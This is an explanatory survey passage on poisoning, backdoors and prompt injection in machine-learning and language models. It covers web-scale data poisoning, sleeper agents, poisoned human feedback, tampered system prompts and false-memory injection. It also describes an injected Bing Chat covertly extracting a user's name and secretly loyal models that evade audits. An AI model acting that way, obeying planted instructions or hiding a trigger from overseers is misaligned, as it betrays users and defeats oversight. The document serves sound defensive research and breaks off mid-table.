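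Kearns and Li also showed that, for many simple problems, a learner with unlimited computing time can keep its error within ε as long as β, the attacker's share of the data, is below ε/4. Such a learner can keep its error to about 4% when an attacker controls 1% of the data, though real learners often do much worse.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed only that the attacker could send mail on which the filter would later train, and that this mail would carry the label "spam", as it should. The attacker fills the messages with ordinary words, so that the filter comes to associate those words with spam. Before some smoothing, SpamBayes scores a word as

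(share of spam with the word) / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

In an inbox with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam has a spam score of 0. Adding 100 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to about 0.95. If the attack messages also contain a common word that occurs in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, that word's score rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack does most of its damage through rare words, because the filter has few genuine messages that contain them.

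Nelson and colleagues used 90,000 common words from online discussion groups in their attack messages. When 101 of these messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure is a little misleading because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined. A second version of the attack aimed to block one specific message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages added to a 5,000-message inbox, and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

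Their best defence tested each message before accepting it for training. It trained a small filter with and without the message and compared how many legitimate messages each version got wrong. In a small trial, this caught every message from the broad attack and raised no false alarms. It couldn't distinguish the targeted attack from ordinary spam, because that attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet and so isn't in the test set.

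### Computing the most damaging example

The attack on SpamBayes needed little more than a word list. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed how to calculate the worst example an attacker could add. Their target in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* was a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The attacker adds one example, gives it a fixed label, and chooses its position x_c. Leaving out the term for the margin, the problem is

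maximise over x_c: Σ ℓ(f(x_k), y_k), summed over test examples that the attacker has collected

where f = argmin Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), summed over the training data plus the attacker's example

The second line is ordinary training, and the first is the attacker's attempt to make the result of that training as bad as possible. The two are nested, so the learner has to find a new solution every time the attacker changes the example.

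A model with one parameter shows why the position matters. Suppose it predicts wx and trains with squared error on nine honest examples, all with x = 1 and y = 3. The best w is 3. The attacker then adds one example with y = −3. If the attacker places it at x = 1, it is a mislabelled copy of the others, and retraining gives w = 24/10 = 2.4. If the attacker places it at x = 3 instead, retraining gives w = 18/18 = 1.

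Biggio and colleagues' program copies a real example and flips its label. It retrains the classifier with the copy included, calculates which small move of the copy would raise the loss fastest, makes that move, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The calculation is difficult because each move also alters the trained classifier. For this kind of classifier, however, the alteration is smooth as long as the same training examples determine the boundary, so the program can calculate the direction without retraining for every possible move.

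Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images. In the runs they showed in detail, one added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. In one case, the attack straightened the bottom stroke of a 7, making it look more like a 1. The experiment assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, which they called generally unrealistic, though an attacker could use similar data instead. The added image made up just under 1% of the data, for which Kearns and Li's bound gives a minimum error of only 1%. Their bound applies to the best possible learner, and widely used learners can be far more fragile.

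### Backdoors

Such attacks are easy to notice because they make the model visibly worse. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger; otherwise the model works normally.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network or downloads a finished one. A dishonest trainer copies some of the training pictures, adds a small mark to each copy, gives it a label of their choosing, and trains the network on the copies together with the originals. The network learns the normal task, but it also learns to give marked pictures the trainer's chosen label. In a network that read handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner worked as the mark.

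Their more serious test used 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and it was meant to make a network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The three resulting networks did this for 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker. Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

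A customer would naturally check the network by measuring its accuracy on pictures kept out of training. On clean pictures, an honestly trained network averaged 90.0%, and the three backdoored ones averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. This check can't reveal the backdoor because none of the test pictures contains the sticker. The network with the bomb sticker as its trigger was less accurate on clean speed-limit signs, at 76.3% compared with 88.3% for the honestly trained network, but a customer who has only the backdoored network can't make that comparison.

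The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network that recognized American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. On Swedish signs without the sticker, its accuracy was 74.9%, slightly higher than the 72.7% of a network that had never been backdoored. With the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

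With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the weakness in advance, rather than having to find one as with an adversarial example, and can pick a trigger that nobody would think suspicious. Kearns and Li's theory doesn't cover backdoors, because it measures error on the kinds of inputs that normally occur. They remarked that a learner can ignore examples that almost never come up, since these add negligible error, but inputs containing the trigger are rare only until the attacker decides to use it.

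### Getting poison into a web-scale training set

Most of this research assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways an attacker could do this.

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone training on one has to download the pictures, sometimes years after the list was made. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one decides what the downloader receives. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, a similar collection. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each of ten collections and recorded the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have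 poisoned.

The researchers then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. An attacker can't edit the captions, so the researchers looked for pictures that already had suitable captions, on domains that could be bought for $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image as intended in 60% of attempts. A similar attack, which made a safety filter treat a chosen image as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time.

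The other method is to edit Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and software copies the articles into each snapshot in a predictable order. An attacker can time a malicious edit to appear just before the article is copied, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

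Both problems have fairly simple remedies. The maintainer of a list can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes, and the downloader can reject anything that doesn't match. Six of the ten collections adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The check also rejects pictures that someone has innocently resized, and it doesn't catch pictures that were poisoned before the maintainer collected them. Whoever takes a snapshot can visit pages in random order or wait until editors have had time to undo bad changes.

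Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already used the first method, by searching for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In one collection of 3 million images they found one case, a domain name reseller showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious among a few thousand domains from LAION-400M, in downloads up to August 2022. This is some evidence that nobody had bought domains to poison those two collections, but little can be inferred from it about other collections or methods. Victims of a well-made backdoor would also have no reason to look for one.

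### The 250-document study

Researchers studying poisoned language models used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned text to reach the same percentage, and the attack seemed less practical as models grew. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, with university colleagues, tested this assumption in October 2025.

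Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a given amount of computation. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data, the huge collection of text on which a model first learns to predict the next token. Each poisoned document consisted of an extract from a normal document, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

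They measured success by perplexity, which is a measure of how uncertain a model is about a text. A perplexity of 10 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

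The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. At the 0.1% share used in earlier work, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the larger model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Fine-tuning relies partly on outside contractors, who could also poison the human feedback that developers collect. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. According to the formula they fitted to the results, an attacker who wants 80% success needs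 about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warned that other formulas would also fit the data, but the measurements hardly changed with the amount of clean data.

The study has limits. Gibberish is little more than a nuisance, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. They didn't know whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, well below the size of leading commercial systems. They also didn't put the 72 models through realistic safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished product.

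### Why a count and not a fraction

Kearns and Li's bound depends on the attacker's share of the data. If the attacker has 250 documents and the dataset keeps growing, that share shrinks towards zero, and so does the unavoidable error. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' result, because the bound concerns error on ordinary inputs, and their poisoned models worked normally on those. The backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger, which clean text practically never contains.

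The SpamBayes formula suggests why extra clean data does so little to weaken an attack. If the same 100 attack messages are placed in an inbox ten times as large, where the rare word still occurs in only five legitimate messages, the word's score still rises to about 0.95, because only messages that contain the word can count against the attack. Similarly, a billion more tokens of clean text teach a language model almost nothing about what should follow a string that never appears in them. This is only a partial explanation, since a neural network isn't a table of word counts. Souly and colleagues found that long training on clean text did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor. They also pointed out that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution.

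Damage to a model's general quality still follows the fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares ε of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was close to

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A smooth theory predicts that a should be 2, so that halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and most of the paper is an attempt to explain why. For a developer the important point is that these are separate risks. An attacker who wants to make a large model generally worse has to poison a large amount of text, while one who wants a hidden trigger may need only a few hundred documents.

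### From gibberish to actions

The 250-document study left open whether poisoned pretraining data can plant harmful actions in a model and whether these survive the rest of training. A year later, some of the same researchers took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They built agents, which are models that act through tools, in this case by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could poison only the pretraining text. All later training used clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences about safe answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

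They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was a type of ordinary file path, one that contains a particular company's name and might well exist on that company's machines. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the finished agents ran the planted command at least once in 32 attempts for this share of the test prompts:

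| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting one success in 32 attempts is generous to the attacker, though Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned agents. A check straight after pretraining would also have missed most of the problem, because the attack success rate was low until clean fine-tuning taught the model the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands.

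This supports the concern about larger models, but it doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow. Models of all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so at each poisoning rate, both the number and the share of poisoned tokens were the same for every size. At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much as in the 250 documents. At the lowest rate, 0.0005%, it was about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues had used, and the attack on the largest model still succeeded some of the time. Implanting an action that survives full training may therefore take much more poison than making a model produce gibberish, at least if the attacker wants the attack to work reliably.

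### Whether later training removes the behaviour

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US government research programme on backdoors.

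Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning. In a later 2024 study, which the TrojAI report also covers, Yiming Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, with four aims. The attacks that made the model produce gibberish, shifted its beliefs or made it reveal its prompt all survived later training to a measurable degree, and the gibberish attack did so even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. A backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly didn't survive.

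Souly and colleagues simulated safety training on their language-switching backdoor by training the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and the same training reduced it almost to zero on a smaller open model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a particular phrase made models answer harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training on harmless answers then switched the backdoor off.

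In both of these cases, the later training targeted the kind of behaviour the attacker had planted, teaching the model not to answer in German or not to give harmful answers. The clean training in Hu and colleagues' experiment also included safety preferences, but there was no reason for it to include the trigger or the planted command, and the backdoor survived. This suggests that safety training removes planted behaviour that it happens to cover, and may not remove the rest. *Sleeper Agents* shows that even training aimed at the planted behaviour can fail.

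The effect of model size is also unsettled. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined comments in public discussions that favour one of two rival names. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two experiments differ in many ways. For example, a bias shows in ordinary answers, where fine-tuning can correct it, while a backdoor stays hidden. Neither experiment tested a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

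### Finding the poison or the trigger

A developer can look for poison in the data or for a backdoor in the finished model. Finding a backdoor is hard because the trigger could be almost any text. A Microsoft scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack* tries to reconstruct the trigger without knowing it or the planted behaviour in advance. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The clean sample is too small to rule out frequent false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. The scanner also did worse when the planted behaviour was to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, and it was not tested on models with more than 14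 billion parameters.

Other methods find clues about the trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public copy of a sleeper-agent model, whose trigger is a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about being deployed highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but a human inspector would have known from them where to look next.

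Defenders can also watch for the moment when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work on simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to detect that it is about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) instead compared a model's answers with safe reference answers, and caught 85% of the triggered cases without a false alarm. It tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters. In all this work, researchers had planted the backdoors, and an attacker who knows about a detector can try to design a backdoor that evades it.

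Filtering the training data addresses the problem earlier, and its value is easy to estimate because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant. If 250 documents have to get through and a filter removes 99% of poisoned ones, the attacker has to place 25,000. That makes the attack harder, but the number doesn't grow with the training set, as it would if the attack needed a fixed percentage of the data. Random tokens after a strange marker ought to be fairly easy to filter out, but Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose. Souly and colleagues also mention a 2025 method by Wassim Bouaziz and others that teaches a model a secret response without including that response in the training text, so a filter that searches for the response will find nothing.

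Developers have an advantage against poisoning that they lack against altered inputs, where the attacker can study the finished defence first. As Souly and colleagues point out, a poisoner has to commit to the poisoned documents early, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model with methods the attacker may not have foreseen.

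## Tampering with preferences, rewards and stored instructions

Dietterich and Horvitz also warned that an adversary could change the preferences a system acts on. Their example was a utility model, like the one in the route planner described earlier. A version of that planner with more realistic numbers shows how hard such a change could be to notice. It gives each route a total:

total = minutes + P(crash) × cost of a crash in minutes

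One route takes 20 minutes and has a crash risk of 3 in 100,000. Another takes 25 minutes and has a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the designers count a crash as 500,000 minutes, the totals are 20 + 15 = 35 and 25 + 5 = 30, so the planner takes the slower route. If someone lowers that figure to 100,000, the totals become 23 and 26, and the planner takes the faster route. The choice changes at 250,000, where both totals are 27.5.

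As in the earlier example, no code breaks, and the change would be hard to spot quickly from the crash record. At 1,000 trips a day, the tampered planner would cause about three crashes in 100 days instead of one, a difference that could easily be bad luck. Someone who read the settings might not object, because another designer could honestly have chosen 100,000. The reliable check is to compare the stored number with the one the designers approved, using a record the intruder can't change.

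Language models have no such table of values. Developers instead ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict their judgements, and use its scores to train the chat model. The resulting preferences are spread across the chat model's weights. The company that runs the model then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. Many assistants also save notes about each user and consult them in later conversations. An attacker can try to change any of these, but they differ greatly in how easy they are to reach and to check.

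### Poisoned human feedback

For a prompt p and an answer x, a reward model computes a score r(p, x). Each human comparison has a chosen answer and a rejected one, and training lowers the loss

−log [ 1 / (1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) ]

The fraction in brackets is the reward model's estimated probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 0, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If a dishonest annotator swaps the two labels, the loss rises to 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

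In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who works as one of the annotators. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker wants a chat model that normally refuses such requests but complies when the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful. They used Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

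The reward models were easy to corrupt. Before the attack, the smaller one gave the safer answer the higher score in 73.3% of test pairs that contained the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut this to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% cut it to 28.2%. Accuracy on pairs without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so a developer's ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack.

The chat model was much harder to corrupt. The attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, at both model sizes. In the final stage of training, the chat model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can choose neither the answers nor the labels. Poisoning 3% was enough if all the poisoned prompts concerned a single topic, murder, but the backdoor was then of limited use on other topics.

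Reinforcement learning made the broader attack harder to carry out, but when the attack succeeded, the trigger also unlocked harmful answers on subjects that the poisoned data didn't cover. Fine-tuning a model directly on the same data didn't have this effect.

Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, but some of their assumptions favoured the attacker: the same prompts were used in both stages of training, the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the answers, and nobody checked the labels. The attack would be harder if a second person ranked the answers, and easier if the model learned automatically from the ratings of millions of chatbot users, because strangers could then act as annotators. Filtering out harmful requests wouldn't help, since developers include them on purpose to teach the model to refuse them.

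It is also unclear whether the 5% would hold for a larger dataset. Souly and colleagues later found that attacks on ordinary fine-tuning need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data. Rando and Tramèr used one dataset throughout, so their main results don't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. In one test they poisoned 3% and ran the final stage twice. The attack then worked, but less well than with 5% and a single run, which they took as a sign that the share matters more than how often the model was trained on poisoned examples.

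### Altered system prompts

Changing a system prompt doesn't require training the model. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this lasted a few hours and gives the example of a question about a baseball player's statistics.

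xAI's explanation was that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI reversed the change and promised safeguards so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without a review. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. The company had given the same kind of explanation for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025).

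This account comes from xAI alone, but if it is right, one person with access to a text file redirected a chatbot on a major social network. Users noticed because the change was clumsy. If Grok had given the planted answer only when someone asked about South Africa, many readers might have taken it for the model's ordinary output. The Decoder also reports that xAI has since published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can read them and track changes, though they still have to trust that the published text is what the model receives.

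Two months later an outsider planted a prompt in the Amazon Q coding agent's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. The prompt told the agent to return the programmer's computer to a near-factory state and to delete files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker claimed to have started by submitting an ordinary proposal to change the extension's public code, and wanted to expose what they called Amazon's "security theater".

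The attacker exploited a conventional weakness. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension held a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code, which the next release automatically included. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the attacker's proposal to 13 July and the release to 17 July. It also reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension across all versions.

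A syntax error prevented the planted code from running, so users had no strange behaviour to report. AWS found the problem while investigating a related security issue, then revoked the token, withdrew the release and published a warning on 23 July. A scanner looking for known malware could easily miss the harmful part, which was a paragraph of plain English. But ordinary precautions would have helped, such as a token with narrower permissions or a person checking each change before release. In this case Dietterich and Horvitz were right that AI is as vulnerable as any other software.

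### False memories

An assistant's saved memory is easier to reach, because the assistant writes it during normal use. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were exploiting this for advertising. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant received both as if the user had typed them.

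Microsoft's security researchers noticed the practice while reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. Over 60 days they found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in industries including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts and reported that their effect varied between assistants and over time, so the number of memories changed can't be determined from these figures. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, but few people are likely to look unless they suspect something.

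In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how well a more hostile version works. Their attacker controls a document that the user gives to the assistant, but can't see the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations. For the attack to succeed, the assistant has to store a false memory about the user, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act on it. The overall success rate is the product of the rates for these three steps, so rates of 90%, 95% and 80% would give about 68%.

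When the assistant managed its own memory, models differed widely in how many false memories they stored. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false memories about things like the user's preferences and beliefs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it sends files, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%. The difference came partly from the software around the model, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

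The later steps depended on the subject of the conversation. If it was related to the false memory, a separate model that selected memories retrieved the false one at least 90% of the time. Once it was retrieved, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Both rates were far lower in unrelated conversations. For related tasks, the complete attack on agents succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate because it had stored so few of the false memories.

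Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded, so these results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

Their results for defences resemble those for altered images. A simple instruction not to save memories from outside documents barely helped GPT-5.4, which still stored 96.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. An optimised instruction cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5.4 and 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. When the researchers redesigned the attack with knowledge of that defence, the rate rose to 64.6% for Kimi but stayed at 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

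How the memory works also makes a difference. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added one poisoned passage to something an agent read during its first task, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. They compared five memory systems, all with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They also tested a version of the attack that another model had refined against each system. The table gives the share of later tasks in which each thing happened:

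| Memory system | Agent retrieved the poison | Agent did what the attacker wanted | The same, with the refined attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Graphiti stored the poisoned content almost every time, but it retrieves short facts about relationships between things, and these often left the instruction out. Mem0 stored it only 61% of the time, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest.

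A false memory could also spread. If an agent acts on it, the memory system may save a record of that action, which the agent can later retrieve along with the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries make the attacker's instruction look like an established practice. A user who deletes the original false memory may therefore not have removed the problem.

These experiments mostly began with an empty memory, which helps the attacker. When each memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the poison had to compete with them for retrieval. The agents then did what the attacker wanted in at most about 5% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But an attacker may need only one success, and with Memora the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of the task sequences.

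### Insiders and hidden loyalties

Rando and Tramèr's annotator is an insider, and whoever changed Grok's prompt apparently was too. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop insiders, who need access for their work but aren't authorised to redirect the system. The usual protection is to have a second person approve every change and to keep a log, which is close to what xAI promised. Review works well for a system prompt, because the reviewer can read the new sentence. It works less well for a set of 40,000 human judgements, because honest annotators often disagree, and it fails for a model's weights, because no reviewer can tell what a model prefers by reading billions of numbers.

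If a company's head orders engineers to make a model favour the company's interests, the change isn't an attack by an unauthorised party, but it may still mislead users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) separates open loyalties from secret ones. Public scrutiny, competition and regulation may be able to deal with a loyalty that a developer states in a published document, but they can't do much about one that nobody outside knows of. The paper also mentions a leading model, already in public use, that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

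Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, says in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* that a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and hasn't disclosed this. Its summary of Kwon and colleagues' paper ranks these loyalties by how often they are active and how much the model decides for itself. They range from a backdoor that produces one fixed action after one trigger to a model that constantly judges whether it has a chance to help the actor, and chooses how. Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons training data to create such a model and then uses it to seize power.

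The experimental evidence so far concerns narrow secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour a particular politician in certain situations. Auditors who could only converse with the models rarely detected this, even when they knew which politician to ask about. However, a monitor that read the training data did flag poisoned examples.

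A secretly loyal model has to treat a particular person or organisation differently from similar ones, which gives defenders an advantage. Researchers could look for that difference inside the model, though they might struggle to distinguish loyalty from ordinary knowledge about a famous person. Monitoring the model's behaviour in use could also limit a disloyal model to small, subtle actions. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitor. The self-monitoring that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed has a similar weakness. A developer can reduce the risk by ensuring that nobody who can change the model can also change the monitor.

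## Prompt injection: hostile instructions in what an agent reads

Attackers can redirect a language model by getting it to read text they have written, without access to its training data, weights or system prompt. This is called prompt injection, and it is how the false memories described earlier got into assistants.

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of prompts for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. One prompt told GPT-3 to translate some English text into French. The text was itself a command to ignore the translation and print a joke, and GPT-3 printed the joke. It did so again when the prompt warned that the text might contain a trick. The next day *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem "prompt injection" and argued that it was a security flaw. Developers were building products the same way, by adding a customer's text to the end of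 their own instructions and sending the result to the model.

The first remedies failed within days. Goodside suggested putting the customer's text in quotation marks, but Brian Mastenbrook got around this with text that looked like the end of one translation exercise and the start of another. Some people proposed using a second model to check for injections, so Marco Buono wrote an input that also targeted the checker, which then reported no problem. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

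Willison had hoped for an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. A version of GPT-3 already had both, but injections in the data input still worked. By 16 September 2022, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison admitted to having no idea how to beat the attack reliably. In April 2023, Willison added a note to the original post that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve this separation with the language models then available.

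In these early cases the attacker typed the hostile text, and the victim was usually the developer. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that the text could instead be in material the model retrieves, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. They called this indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no direct access to the victim's assistant, and an innocent user triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question.

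The researchers tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in the code of a web page open beside the chat. In one test, the hidden text directed Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat asked friendly questions about the user's plans and work, learned that the user was a journalist, and then offered a link that would have carried the name to the attacker. The researchers had specified the goal but none of these tactics. They also found that Bing Chat's filters blocked some prompts when a user typed them, but Bing Chat followed the same prompts when they were in a web page.

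Greshake and colleagues also built mock assistants on GPT-4. One read a hostile email and forwarded it to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it. Another fetched new instructions from a mock server each time it answered a question. An attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs. These were all individual examples, most using prepared content, so they showed that such attacks were possible but little about how often they would work.

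### One email, step by step

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their mail and files and send messages. In the system prompt, the developer tells the model to treat emails only as material to summarise. A stranger sends an employee an email containing a command, phrased as routine office business, to find the latest contract and send it to an outside address.

| Step | What happens | Who loses control |
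| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The employee asks for a summary of the day's mail | Nobody yet |
| 2 | The assistant's software puts the emails into the same prompt as the developer's instructions and the employee's request | The developer, whose rule about emails is now just more text that the model may or may not follow |
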